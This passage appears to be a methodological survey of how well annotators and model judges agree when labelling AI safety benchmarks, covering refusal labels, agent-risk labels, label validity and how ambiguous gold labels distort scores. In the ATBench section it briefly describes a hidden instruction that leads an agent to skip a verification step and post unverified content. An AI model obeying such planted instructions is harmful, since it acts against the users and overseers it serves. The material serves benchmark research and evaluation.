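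A vote can also be a fair way to choose a policy, but the team should then add the winning principle to the guidelines so that annotators can apply it to similar items. If the team records only the verdict, the decision is still not well-posed, because nobody could work out the gold label from the item and the guidelines.

The team could also publish how its annotators split, or set no gold label, as VALUEPRISM did for the treatment choices that divided its physicians. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to mark ambiguous cases instead of giving each a single label. They could then test whether a system recognises that experts disagree, which a benchmark with one answer per item cannot test.

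## How well do annotators agree on the labels of AI safety benchmarks?

Some safety labels record what an AI system did, such as refusing a request. Others record how risky something is, what a user wanted, or why an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) went wrong. Annotators may agree more about the first kind, but comparing kappas from different studies is a poor way to check, because the samples differ in difficulty and in how common each label is.

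Studies in which annotators answer several questions about similar material are more useful. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators gave identical answers 98.6% of the time on whether an agent had misused a tool. On two four-level scales, they gave the same score 91.5% of the time for the risk of the agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% for its helpfulness. These rates are not corrected for chance agreement, so the first two may be high partly because misuse and serious risk were rare.

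*AgentBoundary* also reports how often scores were at most one level apart, on the grounds that neighbouring scores often differ only in strictness. Counting such scores as agreement raises the figure for helpfulness to 68.2%, but two people choosing evenly at random among four levels would be that close 62.5% of the time. For tool-call risk, the figure rises only from 91.5% to 91.7%, so nearly all the disagreements about risk were at least two levels apart, which a slight difference in strictness would not explain.

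### Refusals and unsafe replies

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two people label 185 chatbot replies to harmful requests. The team collected the replies in October 2026 and drew the sample at random from each combination of four models and nine test conditions. The annotators judged whether each reply refused and whether it supplied usable content that advanced the harmful aim. Deflecting or giving a safety warning instead of the requested content counted as a refusal. The annotators did not know which model had written a reply or how automatic judges had labelled it.

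| Question | Both yes | Split | Both no | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reply refuse? | 163 | 2 | 20 | 0.946 |
| Did it supply unsafe content? | 14 | 1 | 168 | 0.963 |

These kappas measure agreement before adjudication. The evidence about refusals is strong, but the evidence about unsafe content rests on very few replies, since only 15 of the 185 counted as unsafe after adjudication. The second kappa also excludes two replies that an annotator marked "uncertain". It would be about 0.89 if both were treated as yes/no disagreements.

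Unsafe content is also harder to define than a refusal, because "usable" is a matter of degree. Two automatic judges agreed with the adjudicated refusal labels at kappas of 0.92 and 0.95, but with the unsafe content labels at only 0.78 and 0.76. Almost all their errors on unsafe content were replies that they called unsafe and the human reference did not, six for the first judge and seven for the second.

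In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied a published safety policy to nine sets of 50 to 100 replies. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.786 but ranged from 0.475 to 1, and two of the lowest values have different explanations. In a set called DAN, kappa was 0.527 although the annotators were unanimous on 92% of the replies. If all three labelled every reply, the rarer label made up only about 6% of the total, and this imbalance explains most of the low kappa. In a set called Puzzler, kappa was 0.475 and the annotators were unanimous on only 64% of the replies. The rarer label made up about a third of the total, so the low kappa reflects frequent disagreement.

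### Actions judged by a stated rule

An easily observed action can still be hard to label if it is safe only under certain rules. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested AI agents that operate smartphones. In one example, a user asks for a song and the app requires a paid subscription. Stopping to ask the user is safe, and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. If the agent instead goes to another page, its action belongs in a third category, because it has avoided harm without showing any judgment.

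Two professionals who work on internet products independently labelled a sample of the agents' actions, without knowing which model had produced them or what the reference labels were. Both saw the rule for what an agent may do without asking again. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions (kappa 0.781) and 85.0% of 40 borderline actions (kappa 0.748). Agreement was only slightly lower on the borderline actions, which is surprising, but that sample is small, and the 95% interval for its kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91.

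The labels depend heavily on the scoring rule. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues rescored 200 stored actions by the model Gemini 3.1 Pro under a different rule. The share of safe actions fell from 62.5% to 36.0%, and the share of unsafe ones rose from 7.5% to 34.0%, so at least a quarter of the labels must have changed. Two annotators who assumed different rules could therefore disagree often, even if both watched the screen carefully. The kappas of about 0.75 to 0.78 show how well people apply a rule they have been given.

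### Prompts that depend on what the user wants

Annotators have less information when they judge a prompt, because they have to infer the user's aim. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing dataset for safety classifiers, to create a new one called AIMS. Six students with some training in language technology wrote down what each user seemed to want. They then rated the prompt as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful, without seeing the original label. The team later merged the four levels into "safe" and "harmful".

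The new label differed from the original for 27.5% of the prompts. The students relabelled 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These prompts were unusually difficult, so 27.5% is not an estimate for WildGuardMix as a whole. The paper describes their selection in two ways. In the more detailed account, the team chose prompts that a set of classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Elsewhere, the paper describes them as prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Either method would favour prompts on which people disagree or whose original label is doubtful.

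The students also disagreed with each other. On 225 prompts with more than one annotator, kappa was 0.55 after the team merged the levels. If the two labels were about equally common, the students agreed with each other roughly 78% of the time, compared with 72.5% agreement with the original labels. The gap is small, so we would expect much of the relabelling just from replacing one uncertain judgment with another. Under the earlier yes/no model, these rates would make a student's label right about 87% of the time and an original label about 80%, but the model assumes that every prompt has a right answer, which is doubtful here.

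Ferrao and colleagues note that most disagreements were between neighbouring levels and take this as support for merging them. However, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are also neighbours, and the merger puts the dividing line between them. Annotators who differ only slightly can therefore end up with opposite labels. The students could also flag a prompt for removal, for example as too ambiguous, and the team discarded 11.4% of the annotations, mostly for this reason. Agreement would probably have been lower if the students had been forced to label those prompts too.

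As evidence that the new labels are better, the team trained the same model once on each version. Its average score on two other datasets was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the new ones. The improvement is small and depends on the labels in those other datasets.

### Naming the cause of a failure

Some benchmarks have labels for why something was unsafe as well as whether it was. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 simulated records of agents at work, 497 of them unsafe. Each unsafe record has one label for the source of the risk, one for the agent's failure and one for the resulting harm. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety independently labelled 50 unsafe records, and the team compared their answers with the benchmark's labels.

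| Label | Categories | Matches with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 84.7% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 67.3% |
| Real-world harm | 10 | 84.7% |

Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to failure modes that are close in meaning. In one example that supports this, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat channel. This could be "improper tool use", which includes trusting a tool's output without validating it, "procedural deviation", which includes leaving out a required step, or another category that covers unverified information. When several labels are plausible, annotators are supposed to choose the one most central to the chain of causes, but two careful people could disagree about which that is. For the risk source, they are supposed to choose the *earliest* factor that made the situation unsafe, which is easier to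 determine.

These match rates don't measure how well the students agreed with each other. One student chose the benchmark's failure mode for 70% of the records and another for 60%, so those two could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 30% to 90% of the records. If they agreed on 90%, they both chose the same alternative to the benchmark's label on 30% of the records, which would cast doubt on those labels.

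The study also can't show how well annotators agree on the basic safe/unsafe label, since all 50 records were unsafe. The evidence for that label is an audit in which members of the author team reviewed all 1,000 records. They changed only five safe/unsafe verdicts, along with 165 of the more detailed labels. But they were checking existing labels, and people tend to accept a label they are shown.

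### Replies near a policy boundary

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 language settings, and its rules come from regional AI regulations. The researchers had five language models decide whether each item broke a given rule and kept only items on which at least four agreed. Crowd workers fluent in the relevant language then judged a random sample of 20 items of each of four types per language, with the rule in front of them. Ten workers judged each item.

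Individual answers matched the models' labels 81.6% of the time overall, with 88.1% for simple requests and 72.6% for chatbot replies. Zhao and colleagues had designed the replies to fall close to the boundary of a rule. Some safe replies, for instance, seem to go along with a harmful request before gradually steering away from it.

Taking the majority of the ten answers raised the match rate for replies to 82.7%. Zhao and colleagues offer this as further evidence for the labels, but the majority would have matched about 89% of the time if every label were right and each person independently had a 72.6% chance of finding it. At that rate, about 28 of the 260 replies would have had a tie or a majority against the label, but about 45 did. Disagreement with the labels was concentrated on particular replies, whose labels may be wrong or whose rules may be open to interpretation. Some replies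 may also have been so subtle that most crowd workers misjudged them, so specialists in the regulations should check these 45 first.

### Agreeing on the order but not on the level

Suppose two annotators rank ten replies in the same order of risk, but one calls the riskiest three harmful and the other the riskiest five. They disagree only on the labels for the fourth and fifth replies, and alpha is 0.60. If a researcher tests them only on the third to sixth replies, alpha falls to 0.13, even though their labels haven't changed. Samples of contested items, like the one in AIMS, can therefore make agreement look little better than chance when annotators differ only modestly in their cut-offs.

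*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people can recognise an order of risk. It sorts images, requests and replies into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. The levels were assigned automatically, and those for requests and replies combined the verdicts of three classifiers. The team thought people would struggle to choose among five levels, so it asked three annotators to say which of two items was riskier, or whether they were equally risky.

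| Difference between the two items | Same order as the dataset | Judged equal | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

When both items had the same level, annotators judged them equal 67.6% of the time. Annotators therefore largely recognised big differences in risk, but were much less reliable at telling neighbouring levels apart. The study did not test whether they agreed with each other, because only one person judged each of the 1,500 pairs. The levels also reflect how much the classifiers disagreed about an item, not how much harm it could do. A dangerous request that divides the classifiers gets a lower level than a mild insult that they all flag.

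The automatic judges in the refusal study are a clearer case of different cut-offs. In an earlier pilot, one judge labelled 152 of 2,376 replies (6.4%) unsafe. Another labelled 413 (17.4%) unsafe, including 147 of the first judge's 152. Kappa was only 0.47, but the second judge seems to have applied much the same idea of harm with a lower cut-off. If a benchmark reports the share of unsafe replies, its judges need to agree on the cut-off as well as on which replies are more harmful.

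Where a benchmark sets the boundary between labels also affects whether they meet a minimum alpha. In *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), annotators decided whether a safety system should allow a request or reply, add a warning, ask for further review, or refuse. Two people independently labelled each of 27,819 cases and agreed on 85.5% of them, with an alpha of 0.755. Only 2% of their disagreements were between "allow" and "refuse", while 36% were between "allow" and "warn". Readers can use the published counts to calculate how agreement would change if the benchmark merged the four actions into two.

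| Where the line falls | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Allow / warn, review or refuse | 91.9% | 0.83 |
| Allow or warn / review or refuse | 91.8% | 0.78 |
| Allow, warn or review / refuse | 95.2% | 0.80 |

The annotators' judgments are the same in every row. If the minimum alpha is 0.80, the first line passes, the second fails and the third is almost exactly at the limit. The third has the highest raw agreement but not the highest alpha, because refusals make up only 14% of the labels. A team should choose the line that suits the benchmark's purpose and then measure agreement there, because choosing the line with the highest alpha could change what the labels mean.

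### What to check in a report of agreement

| Study | Decision | Items | Annotators | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Refusal; unsafe content | 185 replies, random within each model and condition | Two | Each other |
| Tang and colleagues | Safe, unsafe or no useful action | 158 representative and 40 borderline actions | Two product professionals | Each other |
| He and colleagues | Which of four actions to take | All 27,819 cases | Two from a pool of five | Each other |
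| Ferrao and colleagues | Safe or harmful prompt | 225 prompts from a difficult subset | Two or more of six students | Each other |
| Li and colleagues | Source, failure and harm | 50 unsafe records | Three graduate students | Audited labels |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether an item breaks a rule | 1,040 items, random within each language and type | Ten crowd workers per item | Labels from models |
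| Wang and colleagues | Which of two items is riskier | 1,500 pairs, grouped by difference in level | One of three people per pair | Levels from models |

The first three studies in the table measured agreement before adjudication, so their figures show what annotators decided alone. Agreement measured after adjudication can be higher because someone has resolved or removed the difficult items. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, dropped eight samples after annotation, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible. Dropping them is a sensible way to clean a benchmark, but agreement on the remaining samples would not show how often the question had no single answer. *AURA-Eval* also kept each annotator's label separate from the final one, so others can compare them.

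Agreement can be higher or lower on selected items than on a random sample. He et al. report 91% agreement on the choice between "warn" and "review", but only for cases where both annotators chose one of those two actions. This excludes every case in which one annotator chose "warn" and the other chose "allow" or "refuse". Across all cases, when one annotator chose "warn", the other did so only 67% of the time.

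People who helped build a benchmark, like VALUEPRISM's physicians, may agree with each other more than a new team would. Outsiders test the written guidelines better, but they may lack knowledge that the task requires. Agreement within one group also may not extend to another. In DICES, the experts and the crowd reached different verdicts on a third of the conversations.

The kappa of 0.781 in the phone study measures how well people agreed when labelling what the agents did. The benchmark scores agents automatically, by comparing their actions with stored examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Reviewers who checked earlier labels during the benchmark's construction could see those labels, so the agreement study is not a blind test of the benchmark's reference answers.

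## Can annotators agree closely on labels that measure the wrong thing?

Annotators can agree closely without recognising what the labels are meant to measure, because they may share a bias, react to the same surface cue, or follow a rule that is easy to repeat but irrelevant.

### A word list in place of a judgment

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 chatbot replies, 20 of which are harmful. Two annotators judge whether each reply is harmful and reach an alpha of 0.63, below Krippendorff's lower threshold. The team then redefines a harmful reply as one that contains a word from a list that includes "kill", "weapon" and "poisonous". Thirty replies contain a listed word, and the annotators disagree on only one reply, where one of them overlooks a word.

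| | Judging harm | Checking the list |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 14 | 29 |
| Split | 12 | 1 |
| Both no | 74 | 70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies that a typical annotator marks (of 20) | 15 | 8 |
| Harmless replies that a typical annotator marks (of 80) | 5 | 22 |

Alpha is now almost perfect, but the labels have little to do with harm. The list marks as harmful a warning that bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas, and it misses a polite explanation of how to track a former partner's phone. Marking 30 replies at random would catch six harmful ones on average, and the list catches only eight. The team cannot learn any of this from alpha, because it depends only on the first three rows.

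Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, tried a similar rule on real texts. They relabelled 100 texts from each of three toxic-language datasets. Under their "strict" label, a text was offensive if it contained any word the annotator considered offensive. Under their "relaxed" label, annotators judged the text by its meaning instead. In one dataset, Jigsaw, the annotators were unanimous on 82% of the strict labels and 64% of the relaxed ones. The strict rule made little or no difference to agreement in the other two, perhaps because each annotator used a personal list of offensive words.

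In SBIC, a dataset where many texts are offensive only by implication, the strict labels matched the original ones on 54% of texts, compared with 86% for the relaxed labels. Chance alone would produce a match on about 48%, given how common each label was. The strict labels agreed well with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, matching it on 83% of texts, compared with 58% for the relaxed labels. Arhin and colleagues use agreement with such classifiers as a rough sign of label quality. But if Detoxify also relies heavily on offensive words, the match only shows that both methods use those words as a stand-in for toxicity.

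A program can apply a word list with perfect consistency. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes C4, a collection of web text whose builders tried to exclude offensive language by removing every document that contained a word from a blocklist. The list began as a way to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "sex", which also appears in plenty of health advice.

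### Five runs of one model

A language model can give nearly identical ratings each time it labels the same items. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) used the model Qwen3.5 to rate 857 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation. Each submission was rated from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainability. Over five runs, the intraclass correlation was between 0.994 and 0.996. This coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the submissions, so inconsistency between runs accounted for about half a percent of it.

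Of the organisations and people who made submissions, 348 had also answered survey questions about the same three concerns, so the ratings could be tested against their answers. Ratings of a concern should correlate with the survey answers about that concern (convergent validity) and more weakly with the answers about the other two (discriminant validity).

| Model's rating of the text | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
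|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.029 | −0.016 | 0.011 |
| Rights | 0.131 | 0.177 | 0.162 |
| Explainability | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.096 |

The ratings did badly on both tests. The correlations for matching concerns, on the diagonal, are all below 0.2, and the rights ratings correlate almost as strongly with the survey answers about explainability as with those about rights.

Noise in the model's ratings cannot explain the low correlations. By the square-root rule used for cross-kappa, it would only multiply a correlation by √0.995, or 0.997. The survey answers are noisy too, but even if their reliability were 0.5, correcting for it would raise the highest correlation only from 0.18 to 0.25.

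More likely, the two instruments measured different things. The model judged whether the text talked about safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. Public submissions are also written for an audience, and business associations expressed much more concern in theirs than their survey answers would suggest, while public authorities expressed less. When Batzdorfer and Santagiustina rewrote the prompt so that the model predicted the survey answers, the correlations were still only 0.046 to 0.163.

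They do not treat the survey as the truth, because its wording and setting also shape the answers. So the study shows that the model's ratings cannot replace the survey, but it does not show which is closer to what people thought. It also covers only one model and one consultation.

*The signal is the ceiling* reports a milder gap of the same kind. GPT models read baseball fans' comments and predicted the score from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the game. The best combination of model and prompt came within one point 69% of the time. About half the fans gave a 9 or 10, so always answering 9 would have come within one point at least half the time. The models did worst when fans complained about problems such as queues or parking, because many of those fans had enjoyed the day anyway. No prompt can recover how much a queue mattered to a fan if the comment leaves that out.

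### Agreement through shared cues

Annotators can also agree because they share a habit that the task didn't call for. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had models from three companies score pieces of writing. One was an investor pitch for a company that would sell private tutoring to Chinese schoolchildren. The models gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. None of them accounted for China's 2021 ban on this kind of business. When the models had to write down relevant background knowledge before scoring, their scores spread out to 3.7, 6.5 and 9.9.

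The same procedure lowered agreement more widely. For texts by the model DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement was based largely on surface features such as fluency and formatting. However, the judges had originally shared a checklist, and under the new procedure each wrote its own scoring criteria. That change would lower agreement even if background knowledge made no difference. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as "content" and "style", restored 62% of total agreement. The tutoring pitch is therefore better evidence for their conclusion than the overall drop.

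Researchers can detect a shared cue more easily when they know the true outcome. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) had people and ChatGPT predict which of 964 speed dates ended with both daters agreeing to exchange contact details.

| Judges | Intraclass correlation | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People who watched the video | 0.92 | 0.31 |
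| ChatGPT, three runs on the transcript | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| People who read the transcript | 0.46 | 0.13 |

ChatGPT rated the transcripts more consistently than the human judges who read them, but no more accurately. Its ratings correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, more strongly than with the dates' actual outcomes. Both ChatGPT and the judges treated a positive tone as a good sign, though tone hardly predicted the outcome, and words like "not" and "never" as a bad sign, though these were slightly more common on successful dates. Accuracy was low partly because of these misread cues and partly because a transcript leaves out much of what attracts people to each other.

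### Correct labels for the wrong reasons

In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) argues that agreement cannot show whether an annotator tested for the construct. The argument is conceptual and draws on the speed-dating study and other published work, with no new data. In its central thought experiment, a boy and a robot in a cave find an inscription about three people who died there. The robot notices the words about death and calls the inscription a warning. The boy knows that a warning turns the reader away from the dead, while a consecration keeps the reader close to them. He calls the inscription a consecration because it tells the reader to follow the names of the dead. If the next inscription is a warning, the robot will label it correctly and the two will agree, although the robot has never considered the distinction.

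The best evidence Pita cites comes from R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who studied models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. The models had learned to predict that it does when the sentences shared most of their words, a shortcut that often gives the right answer. On items designed to make this shortcut fail, their accuracy fell below 10%, while human experts scored 97%.

Another of Pita's examples fits less well, because it mostly shows wrong labels rather than right labels given for the wrong reasons. Four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. The models matched the human codes poorly, and for ten of the nineteen codes their errors depended on who was speaking, which is a serious bias.

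Pita's proposed remedy, grain calibration, splits a construct into yes/no questions drawn from the theory behind it. For the moral value of care, the questions are whether the text mentions suffering, whether a sentient being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. The model must quote the words that support each answer, and an explicit rule fitted to human labels then combines the answers. If the fitted rule depends almost entirely on the first question, the instrument is detecting vocabulary.

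Pita has not yet demonstrated the method. A model could also use a shortcut on each small question, and a quotation shows that supporting words exist but not that the model relied on them. The speed-dating study provides some indirect support. ChatGPT's ratings of thirteen specific signs, such as humour and flirtation, together explained about twice as much of the variation in outcomes as its direct prediction. But Matz and colleagues fitted the combination of ratings to the outcomes, which gave it an advantage over the direct prediction.

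A gold label can be correct even if the annotator chose it for a bad reason. The reason still matters because nobody checks every label, and annotators who follow a cue will be right only where the cue matches the construct. A team can test for this by adding items where the two don't match, such as safety warnings that name poisons, or dangerous instructions written in mild language.

### Judging labels by outcomes

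A third kind of evidence is whether labels predict something that matters. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that education researchers rely too much on agreement and should ask whether labels help predict or improve learning.

In one of their examples, 88 trainee tutors wrote what they would say to a student who had made a mistake, and also answered multiple-choice questions about the same skill. The multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.42 with human grades for the written answers, and at 0.41 and 0.48 with grades from two language models. By this standard, the models graded about as well as people did, and nobody had to assume that the human grades were correct. The correlations are modest, though, and with 88 trainees the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The multiple-choice questions also test the same skill as the written answers,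 so the correlations are closer to evidence of convergent validity than to a prediction of how well the trainees will teach.

The evidence for Tutor CoPilot, an AI assistant that suggests expert teaching strategies, comes closer to a real outcome. Tutors with access to it used more of the good strategies, and their students learned more. Thomas and colleagues call this "close-the-loop validity", but they acknowledge that the study did not link particular strategies to learning gains. The study therefore supports the system as a whole more than the individual labels. Thomas and colleagues also found no evidence in educational AI that such assessments generalise to other people and settings.

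In one of their own cases, raters chose the better of two student answers instead of grading each one, and alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Accuracy rose too, so their cases do not show that agreement is useless.

Labels can also predict an outcome without measuring what they are meant to measure. If graders rewarded long answers, their grades might still predict success, because motivated trainees write more and also work harder. For harmfulness labels, the obvious outcome to predict is someone getting hurt, which is rare and very hard to trace to one chatbot reply. Benchmark builders will therefore usually have to compare their labels with other measures instead.

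### Can an average of noisy labels be valid?

If high agreement does not establish validity, low agreement does not always rule it out either. As with repeated measurements of height, individual ratings can be poor while their average is good. Averaging k ratings leaves the part that all raters share unchanged and divides the variance of their independent errors by k. The reliability of the average is then

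Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

where R is the reliability of one rating. This is known as the Spearman-Brown formula. With R = 0.20, a value at which most researchers would discard the data, it gives:

| Ratings per item | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), people rated how socially attractive they found the characters in written profiles. The intraclass correlation was 0.557 for one person's ratings but 0.992 for the averages, which implies roughly 100 ratings per profile. The profiles designed to be attractive received the highest average ratings and those designed to be unattractive the lowest, which is some evidence that the ratings are valid. Most benchmarks have only two or three annotators per item, so averaging improves the reliability of their labels much less.

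Noise in a human average also limits how well anything else can correlate with it. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three model judges scored legal analyses for comprehensiveness. Alpha was 0.41 among the models but only 0.09 among the people, and each model's correlation with the human average was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the models share a pattern of their own. That may be right, and in Mao's astronomy pilot, two models also agreed far more closely than the human readers did. But if one person's scores have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the three people had in common would be expected to correlate with that average at only √0.23, or 0.48. The models' correlations are lower than this, but they are much weaker evidence against the models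 than they would be if the maximum were 1.

### Errors that do not cancel

Averaging removes only independent errors. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that choose the better of two replies. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/ρ, or about 4.9.

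Ignoring the correlation can change a study's conclusion. In 28% of samples from one part of the data, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between two sets of replies, while a test that counted each item once did not.

Three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Some of this correlation may come from the benchmark, because when a gold label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If three judges err independently on 5% of items and 3% of the gold labels are wrong, each judge will seem 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation,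 but they report this for the main panel, whose judges were right only about 63% of the time. When judges rarely err, wrong gold labels make up a much larger share of their apparent errors.

Averaging judges' scores does not remove a bias they share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that combining several models' scores for texts in Indian languages brought the scores closer to the models' common tendency but not closer to human judgment.

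Averaging also fails when raters answer different questions. Suppose raters score how harmful replies are from 0 to 10, but half take "harmful" to mean dangerous and half take it to mean rude. Polite instructions for making a bomb get a 10 from the first half and a 0 from the second. An insulting refusal gets the reverse. Both replies average 5, and adding more raters would only make that average more precise.

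Correlations between pairs of raters can show whether the raters are answering the same question. If they are, and their errors are independent, every pair should correlate weakly but positively. If they are answering two different questions, they will fall into two groups, with high correlations within each group and low or negative correlations between them. The team should then report each group's average separately or decide which question it meant to ask.

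## What does an ill-posed labelling task do to benchmark scores, and how can it be repaired?

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no items. The guidelines determine the answer to 800 of them, but both labels are equally defensible for the other 200. The builders store one gold label for each of those 200, in effect picked at random. A system that never makes a mistake will match the gold label on all 800 well-posed items and on about half of the others, so it will score about 90%. No improvement to the system could recover the missing ten points, even though they look like errors.

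Two flawless systems can also get different scores. If they choose independently, they will give different answers to about 100 of the 200 items, and the gold label will match one or the other at random. The gap between their totals therefore behaves like the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 coin tosses. Its standard deviation is √100 = 10 items, or 1 percentage point, so one system will lead by at least a point in about a third of such comparisons. If one of the two missed eight well-posed items, it would still beat the flawless one about a fifth of the time.

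A bigger benchmark reduces this noise. With 10,000 items and the same share of indeterminate ones, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3 points, although the flawless system still scores about 90%. A score far above 90% would be suspicious, because the system has probably seen the gold labels in training or learned the builders' habits. To reach 97% on the smaller benchmark, for example, a system would have to match at least 170 of the 200 arbitrary choices, which is practically impossible by luck.

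### Gold labels that lean one way

Benchmark builders have habits, so their choices are often not random. Suppose a strict reader would label all 200 replies harmful, a lenient reader would label them all harmless, and both readings fit the guidelines.

| Gold labels on the 200 items | Strict system | Lenient system |
|---|---|---|
| Half strict, at random | 90% | 90% |
| 70% strict | 94% | 86% |
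| All strict | 100% | 80% |

Neither system makes a mistake in any row. Adding items does not shrink the gap, and only makes it look more certain.

Systems can easily pick up such a leaning from their training data. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) cites a classifier trained on one annotator's labels that matched that annotator's test labels much better than another's. In a more recent example, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four sets of photographs in which systems must find and name objects. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, they marked 63,348 objects, compared with 39,597 in the original labels. Three models trained on the original labels scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 against those labels, but only about 27 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose model,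 rose from 29 to 39 and moved from fourth place to first.

KITTI's main problem was missing labels rather than indeterminate items, partly because the original labels had marked some regions to be ignored. The original gold labels still affected the ranking, as the table shows, because they favoured systems that had learned their conventions. On the other three benchmarks, scores moved by up to about ten points and the order of the models changed little.

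### How many hard items can a good kappa hide?

With some strong assumptions, a team can estimate the number of indeterminate items from ordinary agreement data. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman divide items into easy ones, on which annotators always agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator tosses a coin. If h is the share of hard items and the two labels are equally common, two annotators agree on 1 − h/2 of all items. Chance agreement is 1/2, so

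κ = ((1 − h/2) − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1 − h

Kappa then equals the share of easy items. The benchmark with 200 indeterminate items would have a kappa of 0.80 and almost the same alpha. It would meet Krippendorff's stricter threshold even though the annotators had guessed on one item in five.

Removing the items on which two annotators disagree gets rid of only about half the hard items, because two annotators guessing between two labels agree half the time. About 100 of the 200 hard items would remain among the 900 that the annotators agreed on. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that, at 95% confidence, there could be as many as 125. They conclude that chance alone could separate two equally good systems by up to 35 items, or 3.9% of the test. That limit is very cautious, because it comes from an inequality that holds for any distribution. The normal approximation, which they allow for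 large samples, gives about 16 items, or 1.8%.

Requiring more annotators to agree works much better:

| Annotators who must all agree | Hard items that remain | Share of the retained set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 11% |
| 3 | 50 | 6% |
| 5 | 12 or 13 | 1.5% |

A project with low overall agreement can therefore still produce a clean test set. In one of the paper's examples, five annotators have a kappa of only about 0.64 but all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, and they probably labelled at most 5% of those at random.

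The assumption that annotators label hard items as if tossing a coin is the weak point. It fits some of the same team's work on metaphor, where annotators withdrew certain labels when they looked again four to eight weeks later. But people often lean towards the same label on a hard item. If 80% of annotators favour it, five of them will all agree about a third of the time instead of one time in sixteen, and many more hard items will be mistaken for easy ones.

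Random and systematic errors in the gold labels also affect scores differently. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite simulations in which random label noise made a classifier's measured accuracy lower than its real accuracy. When an annotator overused one label, measured accuracy was often too high, because the classifier had learned to overuse that label too.

### Human agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a system could reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulated annotators in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Each item had one feature, and the higher its value, the more likely an annotator was to say "yes". A model learned from 1,000 of these noisy labels, half from each of two annotators,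 and then labelled 100 new items. Its average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while their kappa with each other was 0.16.

The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. Similarly, experts in the earlier yes/no model matched a perfect gold label more often than they matched each other.

The highest possible score therefore depends on how the team made the gold labels. Suppose 70% of annotators favour one label on each of the 200 contested items. Two annotators would then agree on 91.6% of the benchmark. A system that always gives the popular label would match one annotator's labels 94% of the time and the majority vote of a very large panel almost 100%.

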